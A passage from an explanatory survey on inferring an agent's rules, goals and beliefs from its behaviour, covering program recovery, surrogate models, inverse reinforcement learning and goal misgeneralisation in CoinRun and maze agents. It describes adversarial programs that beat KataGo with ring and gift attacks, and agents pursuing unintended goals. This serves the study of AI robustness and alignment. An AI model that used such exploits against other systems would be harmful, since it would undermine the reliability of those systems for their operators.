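Suppose a researcher proposes a rule and checks it against the policy in n independent trials without finding a disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

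p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a policy agrees with a proposed rule in all of 50 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of disagreement is about 6%. After 1,000 trials without a disagreement, the bound is 0.3%. It never reaches zero, so even a policy with a perfect record may sometimes depart from the rule.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. A thousand parcels from July are weak evidence about December if December's parcels are heavier.

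The other condition is that the states are independent, and states from the same run usually aren't. If a policy agrees with the rule on all 200 parcels on each of 100 days, treating the 20,000 decisions as independent gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of disagreement. But if the policy departs from the rule only when the van is still empty at four o'clock, a day contains either a whole series of disagreements or none. Counting days is safer. If the days are independent, the record supports the claim that fewer than 3% of days contain any disagreement.

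A low rate of disagreement per decision can also mean a high rate per run. If disagreements occur independently in 0.1% of decisions, about 18% of 200-parcel days contain at least one. Each disagreement can lead the van into a different series of later states.

### Recovering hidden programs from their play

Researchers can measure how well an investigator infers a policy if they know the policy and the investigator does not. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 75 hidden programs, 15 in each of five games: BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. Language models had written the programs for earlier coding tournaments. Rahmani and colleagues selected 40 working and varied programs per game from about 15,000 files, then used the 15 strongest from each game as targets. The targets were 29 to 443 lines of code long.

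The investigators were twelve language models. Each began with a simple working program and had five rounds to turn it into a copy of the target. In every round, the model received records of 20 games between the target and other programs from the pool, and a list of states where its current copy chose a different action from the target. It then had 30 steps for reading files, running analyses and editing code. It could also write up to five probes, which are opponents designed to expose more of the target's behaviour. Probes allowed active observation, in addition to the passive observation of reading the supplied records. To see how the target acted in a particular state, the model had to write an opponent that might steer the game there, because it could not set the state directly.

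Rahmani and colleagues scored each copy by comparing its action with the target's in each state of new games between the target and opponents from the pool. The distance between two actions runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In poker, folding when the target plays on also counts as 1, but a bet of a different size from the target's counts as partly right. For a player with 1,000 chips, the distance between a bet of 90 and a bet of 100 is 0.015.

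The main result is that the models eliminated between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the starter program's distance from its target. In BattleSnake, GPT-5's copies still got about one move in seven wrong. The most successful models on this measure matched up to 7 of the 75 targets almost perfectly. The scores somewhat overstate how close the final copies were, because they use each copy's best round, and between 16% and 55% of copies, depending on the model, ended worse than they had been earlier.

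These percentages do not measure how much behaviour can reveal, since GPT-5.5 reached 83% with different software around it and more reasoning. Underdetermination was not the main obstacle, because the models mostly failed to find even one program that fitted, although the test states came from the same kind of games as the records.

Rahmani and colleagues compared active and passive observation for four of the models. By their count, probes improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, though the printed averages suggest at most 15. The average improvement was 0.013 on the distance scale. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved most, by 0.052, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B did not improve on average. For GPT-5.4-mini in BattleSnake, the distance was 0.32 with probes and 0.21 without.

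Even the larger gains are uncertain. When Gemma repeated the Halite task, its distance for the same target typically varied by about 0.2 between runs. If other models vary as much, the difference between two averages over 15 targets has a standard error of about 0.075, which is similar in size to the Halite gains of 0.056 for GPT-5 and 0.087 for DeepSeek. In poker, DeepSeek's average fell from 0.12 without probes to 0.05 with them, but a single broken program among the 15 would produce the spread seen in the scores without probes.

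The gains were small partly because a probe has to be a working program with a purpose. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive for a long time and so expose the target to more varied situations, but GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. The scoring probably also kept the gains small, because the test states came from ordinary games. Probes are most useful for separating rules that agree in such games, where telling the rules apart earns almost no credit. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how much probes help to identify a rule.

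Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether the copies were useful. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, over five rounds and about 81,000 simulated games in total. The models had no information about the target, the recovered copy, or the target's real code. All five models' programs won more often with the copy than with no information, and more often still with the real code. The targets were the five best recovered in each of four games, so a typical copy might help less.

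Weaker models appeared to gain more from the copies. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the gain is the win rate with the copy minus the win rate without it. Bad luck in the games without the copy lowers a model's baseline and raises its apparent gain. But the strongest models' gain from the copies faded over the rounds as they learned from playing, while for some weaker models it persisted, which supports the interpretation.

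The targets were unusually well suited to this kind of inference. They were fixed programs that did not learn, hide their strategy or react to probes. More importantly, each target was certain to have a short program that reproduced it exactly, and language models had written that program in a style that other language models could plausibly guess. Neither is guaranteed for a trained neural network. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that different programs can behave almost identically over a limited number of games, so a recovered program may be only one of many that fit.

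### Surrogates and what their fidelity measures

A recovered program is a surrogate, and researchers fit surrogates to neural policies in much the same way. To fit a decision tree, they record the policy's states and actions, and an algorithm looks for the input and threshold that best split the record into groups with uniform actions. One common measure of disorder in a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its actions. A group with equal numbers of "take" and "leave" scores 0.5, and a group with only one action scores 0. The algorithm keeps splitting the groups until the tree reaches a set size.

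Different decision trees can predict the same recorded behaviour about equally well. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) grows trees that predict an agent's action, its future reward and the next change in its state, with adjustable weights for the three. Bewley and Lawry tested the method on a simulated car on a straight road, using 10,000 observations of each of four driving policies. Trees grown to predict only actions divided the states differently from trees grown to predict all three, but had virtually the same error in predicting actions. A reader could not tell from that error alone which division to attribute to the agent.

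The usual measure of fidelity is the share of recorded states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the policy. This share needs a baseline, because if the van's policy leaves 90% of parcels, a surrogate that always leaves the parcel has a fidelity of 90%. Two remedies are to give more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return, and to let the surrogate act by itself and compare its return with the policy's.

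Letting the surrogate act alone is a harder test, because its small errors change which states come next. A surrogate that leaves a few too many parcels behind may have a half-empty van at four o'clock, a state the original policy never reached. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of handling this problem. Behaviour cloning fits the surrogate once, to states that the original policy visited. DAgger lets the surrogate run, adds the states it reaches to the training data with the actions the original policy would take there, and refits the surrogate.

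DAgger produced better surrogates on simple control tasks and simulated robots. Typical scores on the simple tasks were between 0.8 and 0.9, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the original. Even with the best method of fitting, typical scores were below about a third on robots and below about a fifth on Atari games. These averages include very small trees and networks, so they understate what the best surrogates can do. High agreement with a policy doesn't guarantee similar strength, as *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found for agents in a card game.

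*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses graphs as surrogates. Each node represents either a game feature or an action, and an arrow means that changing one feature appears to change another when the rest stay fixed. A statistical model estimates each effect from recorded games, and the method draws an arrow only if a 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. To predict an action, the method combines the predictions from all the features with arrows pointing to that action.

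| Game | Linear model | Decision tree | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a small strategy game) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The percentages are the shares of actions predicted correctly, counting only states where the graph had at least one arrow to the action. The graphs did best in three of the games, but their margins over the trees are small given how different their structures are. In PongDuel, either a set of thresholds or a network of causes would correctly predict about nine actions in ten.

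Zhang and colleagues claim only that the graphs are faithful to behaviour "over collected trajectories", not that they recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations. Some arrows may reflect the game's rules rather than the agent's strategy. In their strategy game, more barracks lead to more light units, but players produce light units in barracks, so the arrow would appear for many policies that build both.

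A surrogate can also mislead because the policy's own behaviour determines which states are recorded. If the van is nearly always full by late afternoon, time of day and free capacity are correlated in the record. A tree might then split on time even though the network responds only to capacity, and its fidelity on visited states would barely drop. Testing the policy with an empty van late in the day would reveal the difference. Even a surrogate that passed every behavioural test might not share the network's mechanism, and more than one explanation can also fit a network's internals.

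### Searching for revealing situations

Researchers can have a program search for informative states instead of waiting for them to come up. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, apply an evolutionary search to a policy's starting positions. The search favours starts whose trajectories differ from those already collected, whether in the route, in how much of the environment the agent covers, or in how confident the policy is in its actions. Altmann and colleagues report that in small grid worlds, the resulting demonstrations were significantly better than random ones by their measures. In continuous control tasks, the method was most informative for policies early in training.

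Choosing varied trajectories is reasonable when nobody has a particular alternative rule in mind, but the new trajectories may not distinguish between two plausible rules. In a 9 by 9 grid, a researcher could instead try all 81 starting positions.

Training another agent to make the policy fail makes the search more targeted. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which two players share a cramped kitchen, an adversarial partner can ruin the score just by refusing to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore restricts the search to partners that are not merely sabotaging the game. One such partner revealed that a fixed policy relied on the two players moving around each other clockwise. With a partner that follows the same convention, the policy looks as if it avoids collisions in general.

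Ordinary matches between agents can hide similar differences. In the card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports that closely matched agents were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through continuations. A "visit" is one step of that search, and more visits per move make the program stronger. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, so there was a record of how it played in a huge number of games.

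Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so by the 3/n bound its true win rate was below 0.3%. That bound applies only to this adversary. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary won all 1,048 games against that program playing without search.

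The new attack lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value output typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Search made the attack harder but did not stop it. The adversary won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already far above human level, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

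Human amateurs can beat the adversary. It beats KataGo because KataGo's rule for protecting groups has an exception that ordinary opponents almost never trigger. Years of games fitted both the rule "KataGo defends its large groups when they are in danger" and the same rule with an exception for groups that form a ring. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

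A Go expert on the team also worked out the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Using an inferred strategy successfully against a new opponent is much stronger evidence that the inference is correct than showing that the strategy matches past moves.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. Against a network from May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others, each against newly trained adversaries.

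| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
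| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different architecture (vision transformer) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search helps KataGo against some of the attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the retrained ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the defender used 65,536 visits.

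Defending against a known attack was easy, and after nine rounds of training the final defender beat all the earlier attackers in the series. But it lost to new variants that differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way. Even after a long run of wins, "KataGo has learned to handle rings" would therefore be a poor description of the defended networks' rule, because whatever they learned does not cover all the variants that a person's concept of a ring does.

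KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arises because its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, determines whether a group will survive by a local procedure that fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture without that restriction. It had the same weakness, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. The result is evidence against the architecture as the cause, but it doesn't show how either network evaluates a group, because the transformer may also have learned a local procedure. Tseng and colleagues consider training by self-play a likely remaining cause.

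An adversary's win rate shows only that a policy is at least that exploitable, so an unsuccessful search for weaknesses is hard to interpret. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The defender was still vulnerable when it searched more deeply, since the last attacker of the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

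*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited the attacks on KataGo as an example of the flaws in programs trained this way. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents as one possible remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a fighting game, two such methods generally made policies harder to exploit than single-player training did. But a newly trained opponent learned to beat each of the policies more than half the time, and human players could beat them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

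## Goals inferred from behaviour

The attacks on KataGo exposed an exception to one of its rules, but few people would doubt that it plays to win. The goals of many other policies are uncertain. The main formal method for inferring what a policy aims at, and so for making goal claims, is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from a policy or recorded trajectories and looking for a reward function that would explain them.

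The simplest version assumes that the policy is optimal. The action it chooses in each state must then have a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. An observer who knows the policy and the environment can write each Q-value as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each comparison becomes a linear inequality. Any reward function that satisfies all the inequalities is a candidate. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there may be infinitely many candidates. Most earlier methods chose among them by rules of thumb.

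Other versions allow for mistakes. They need an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a behavioural model. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage). If taking a parcel is worth 2 euros more than leaving it and β is 1, the van takes it 88% of the time.

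### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

If every outcome has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for final states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the van starts at a depot and finishes at a garage, with an optional stop at a market. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 2 at the depot, 20 at the market and 0 at the garage.

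| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to market | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Market to garage | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Depot to garage | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 6 |

Under the original reward, the route through the market returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the direct route returns 8. Under the shaped reward, they return 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 and 6. The market route returns 1 more in both cases. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, so every route from the depot returns 2 less under the shaped reward. Yet the shaped reward looks like a strong desire to reach the market and a dislike of leaving it, while the original gives no reward for getting there.

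In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which aspects of the reward function each kind of data cannot determine, even in unlimited amounts. None of these kinds of data can determine the rewards for transitions that cannot happen.

| What the observer sees | What else remains open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
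| A Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann policy | The same, plus all rewards in places the agent cannot reach |
| Error-free comparisons of short trajectories | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and sign |
| Comparisons with Boltzmann errors | Nothing |

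A van's mistakes can show how much better one option is than another, if it errs more often when the difference is small. An optimal van's choices show only which option is better, because it takes the better one whether the difference is a cent or 100 euros. Inferring the size of the difference from mistakes works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor and so does not affect predictions. But how reward is divided among outcomes can matter a great deal. Suppose a mountain road leads to sun or snow with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for snow average the same as 5 for each, so both explain the same choices. If it starts to snow every day, the two predict different choices. Skalse and colleagues prove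 that wherever the environment's dynamics change, the inferred reward may be almost arbitrary. This result applies only when rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

### What chosen environments can identify

Observers can learn more about an agent's goals if they choose its environments. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. An observer cannot distinguish these goals from one maze. If the observer builds walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y, then it values y.

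Amin and Singh prove that an observer with complete freedom over the environment can identify the rewards of all states to any precision, apart from their scale and a constant. The procedure resembles a knockout tournament followed by a series of bets:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. The preferred states go on to the next round until only the best one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
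2. In every other state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. The observer narrows down the α at which the agent switches, halving the range each time. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the state's reward is 1 − α.

Each environment tests all the states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the two tournaments take about seven rounds each and the gambles take another seven, so about 21 environments are enough.

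Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, however strange, and that its reward is fixed and depends only on the state. It also assumes that the observer can see the agent's whole policy and create any transitions at all, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Even if they do hold, no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward, meaning one that is the same in every state.

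Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. Even with the best of 100 random mazes, observing behaviour in a single maze left at least one square's estimated reward off by more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible effectively reduced the error.

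### Separating goals from irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They write about people, but the argument applies to any policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the "planner", their term for whatever turns a reward into a policy, rationally or not.

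1. For any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One example is a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward.
2. The policy therefore rules out no reward at all.
3. More observation does not help, because the argument already grants the observer complete knowledge of the policy.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be.

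The sensible explanation of the van's behaviour is that its goal is high fees and it is good at getting them. Another is that its goal is low fees and it is consistently bad at getting them. Two absurd explanations are that the van has no goal and follows its policy regardless, or that it gets a point for each action its policy prescribes and always takes the action with the most points.

The fourth step is surprising because simplicity normally eliminates absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain the policy are enough to compute it, so the policy's shortest program is at most slightly longer than theirs. Turning the policy into an absurd explanation takes only a few more lines, so the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length. A realistic account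 of a person is probably much longer, because it must specify details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last claim is a conjecture supported only by examples.

Simplicity depends on the language here too, and in a contrived programming language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that in any reasonable language the few extra lines add little to the program's length. A more important qualification is that an absurd explanation can be short because it contains the sensible one. The shortest program for "follow this policy regardless" might calculate what a fee-maximiser would do and then set the reward to zero. Behaviour would still not determine which part to call the reward, but the fee calculation would be present in the network for anyone able to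 examine its internals.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. An observer could build in such assumptions, for instance that failing to reach a goal does not mean wanting to fail. Another response, described by Skalse and Abate, is to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 but met significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them.

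How much the problem matters depends on the use. Explanations that produce the same policy make the same predictions as long as the planner stays the same, so a forecaster can predict the van's choices without choosing between them. The choice would matter if further training improved the planner, because a van that had been trying to minimise fees and failing would then start to earn less.

### Unknown beliefs

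An agent's beliefs may make it unpredictable even if it is rational and its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A succeeds in 40% of cases and B in 60%, and the AI knows exactly how each treatment affects patients and their blood pressure. Doctors then give everyone a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had before.

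Two causal models fit all the training data. Under one, A will now succeed in 20% of cases and B in 80%. Under the other, A will succeed in 80% and B in 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose. The data limit B's advantage only to between −40 and +80 percentage points. In other cases the bounds are tight enough to rule out a choice, especially when the new condition was already common in training.

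*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) infers beliefs and desires together from the paths of simulated pedestrians. A pedestrian who stops visiting a favourite place may have lost interest or may believe it has closed. Preferences never change in the simulator, so a break in habits suggests a change in belief. Doering and colleagues also train their network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, and they do not claim that behaviour alone would be enough to identify those beliefs and desires.

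### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Another line of work measures how well a candidate goal accounts for behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict the system's behaviour. For a given goal, they consider agents that pursue it at every level of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. They find the level that best predicts the observed actions and compare its predictions with random guessing.

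In one example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 50% yields ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

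A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how strongly behaviour depends on the goal, not whether the behaviour promotes it. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign would distinguish seeking from avoiding. The score also depends on the environment. If the cheese always lay next to a lamp, "reach the lamp" would score as high as "reach the cheese".

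*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its instructions. This separates a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

### The coin at the end of the level

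In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably, and everything they did on these levels was consistent with seeking the coin.

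Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random accessible places, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal.

A success rate alone can hide the failure, because the route to the end of the level often passes through the coin. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than coin-seeking. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

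"Go to the end of the level" is also only one possible description, since the end wall and the far right coincided in training too. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. By the 3/n bound, it would stop at such a wall less than 3% of the time. This is good evidence for "move right" over "move to the wall", but the behaviour fits equally well with a rule that has no destination, such as pressing right and jumping at obstacles.

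The agent's value function suggested a different goal. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall. A researcher who inferred the goal from the value function would have expected the agent to stop there, but it kept running.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent runs past it. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible would, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

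When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued the moved coin far more often, and more often still when the share was larger. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the position was less effective in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese in the top-right corner, and agents kept relying on location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

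Sometimes the training reward does not determine which generalisation would be correct. In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Because the target's colour and shape never varied during training, both choices are consistent with the reward, and either is a mistake only if the designer intended the other.

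Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a failing agent is pursuing a wrong goal or merely incompetent. The test compares how well two families of models predict a trajectory: agents that head for some destination, and "devices" that respond mechanically to what is in front of them. On a 20 by 20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. However, Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths, and the devices could react only to the neighbouring cell. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it does not show whether the CoinRun agent has a destination.

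### Redirecting a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

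In about 5,000 test mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. But a single rule that weighs closeness to the cheese against a tendency to go to the corner would fit the same data.

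They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They identified by eye 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese's position. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the separating square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels also carry other information that affects the choice.

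Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, at a position corresponding to another part of the maze, often made the network go there and ignore the real cheese, though the control was only partial. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, a measure of how readily the network went to a chosen square averaged 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

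These interventions on the activations change the network's route, but it is less clear that they change a goal. A network that always seeks cheese would also change direction if an edit made it represent the cheese as being somewhere else. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the network's typical response to cheese often had the same effect as preventing it from perceiving the cheese. Adding that response had no effect on cheese-seeking, which should have increased if the response represented motivation.

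### Comparing a language model's moves with its beliefs

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. The model received the grid it moved through as text, with walls and a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The prompt stated the goal, so they tested how well the model's behaviour fitted a known goal and did not have to infer one.

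The share of optimal moves fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model was influenced by keys even when they were useless. With the door gone, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A weak goal of collecting keys would also fit the behaviour, and these tests do not distinguish the two explanations.

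A model may make a non-optimal move because it represents the grid incorrectly. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to decode the contents of each square from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

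| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of non-optimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map at every size, and an accurate map of the model's beliefs should have outperformed the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the probe, which reduces a blurred location to a single square. The 57.9% figure also needs a baseline, because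 there are only four possible moves and a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right by chance.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning. Guessing would achieve 0.1%, but paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a decoder could beat guessing by repeating its first move.

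The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from decoding. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model may store the same information in many places, or the decoded map may play little part in choosing the move.

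## Saliency maps, attributed intentions and over-reading by observers

Mini and colleagues could redirect the maze network only after finding which of its activations responded to the cheese. With agents that play from a screen, researchers often start by asking which parts of the picture affect the network's output. A saliency map shows this as a heat map over the picture. The brightness of an area measures only how much the output changes when that part of the picture is altered, but many people take the bright areas to be what the agent is looking at and the reason for its choice.

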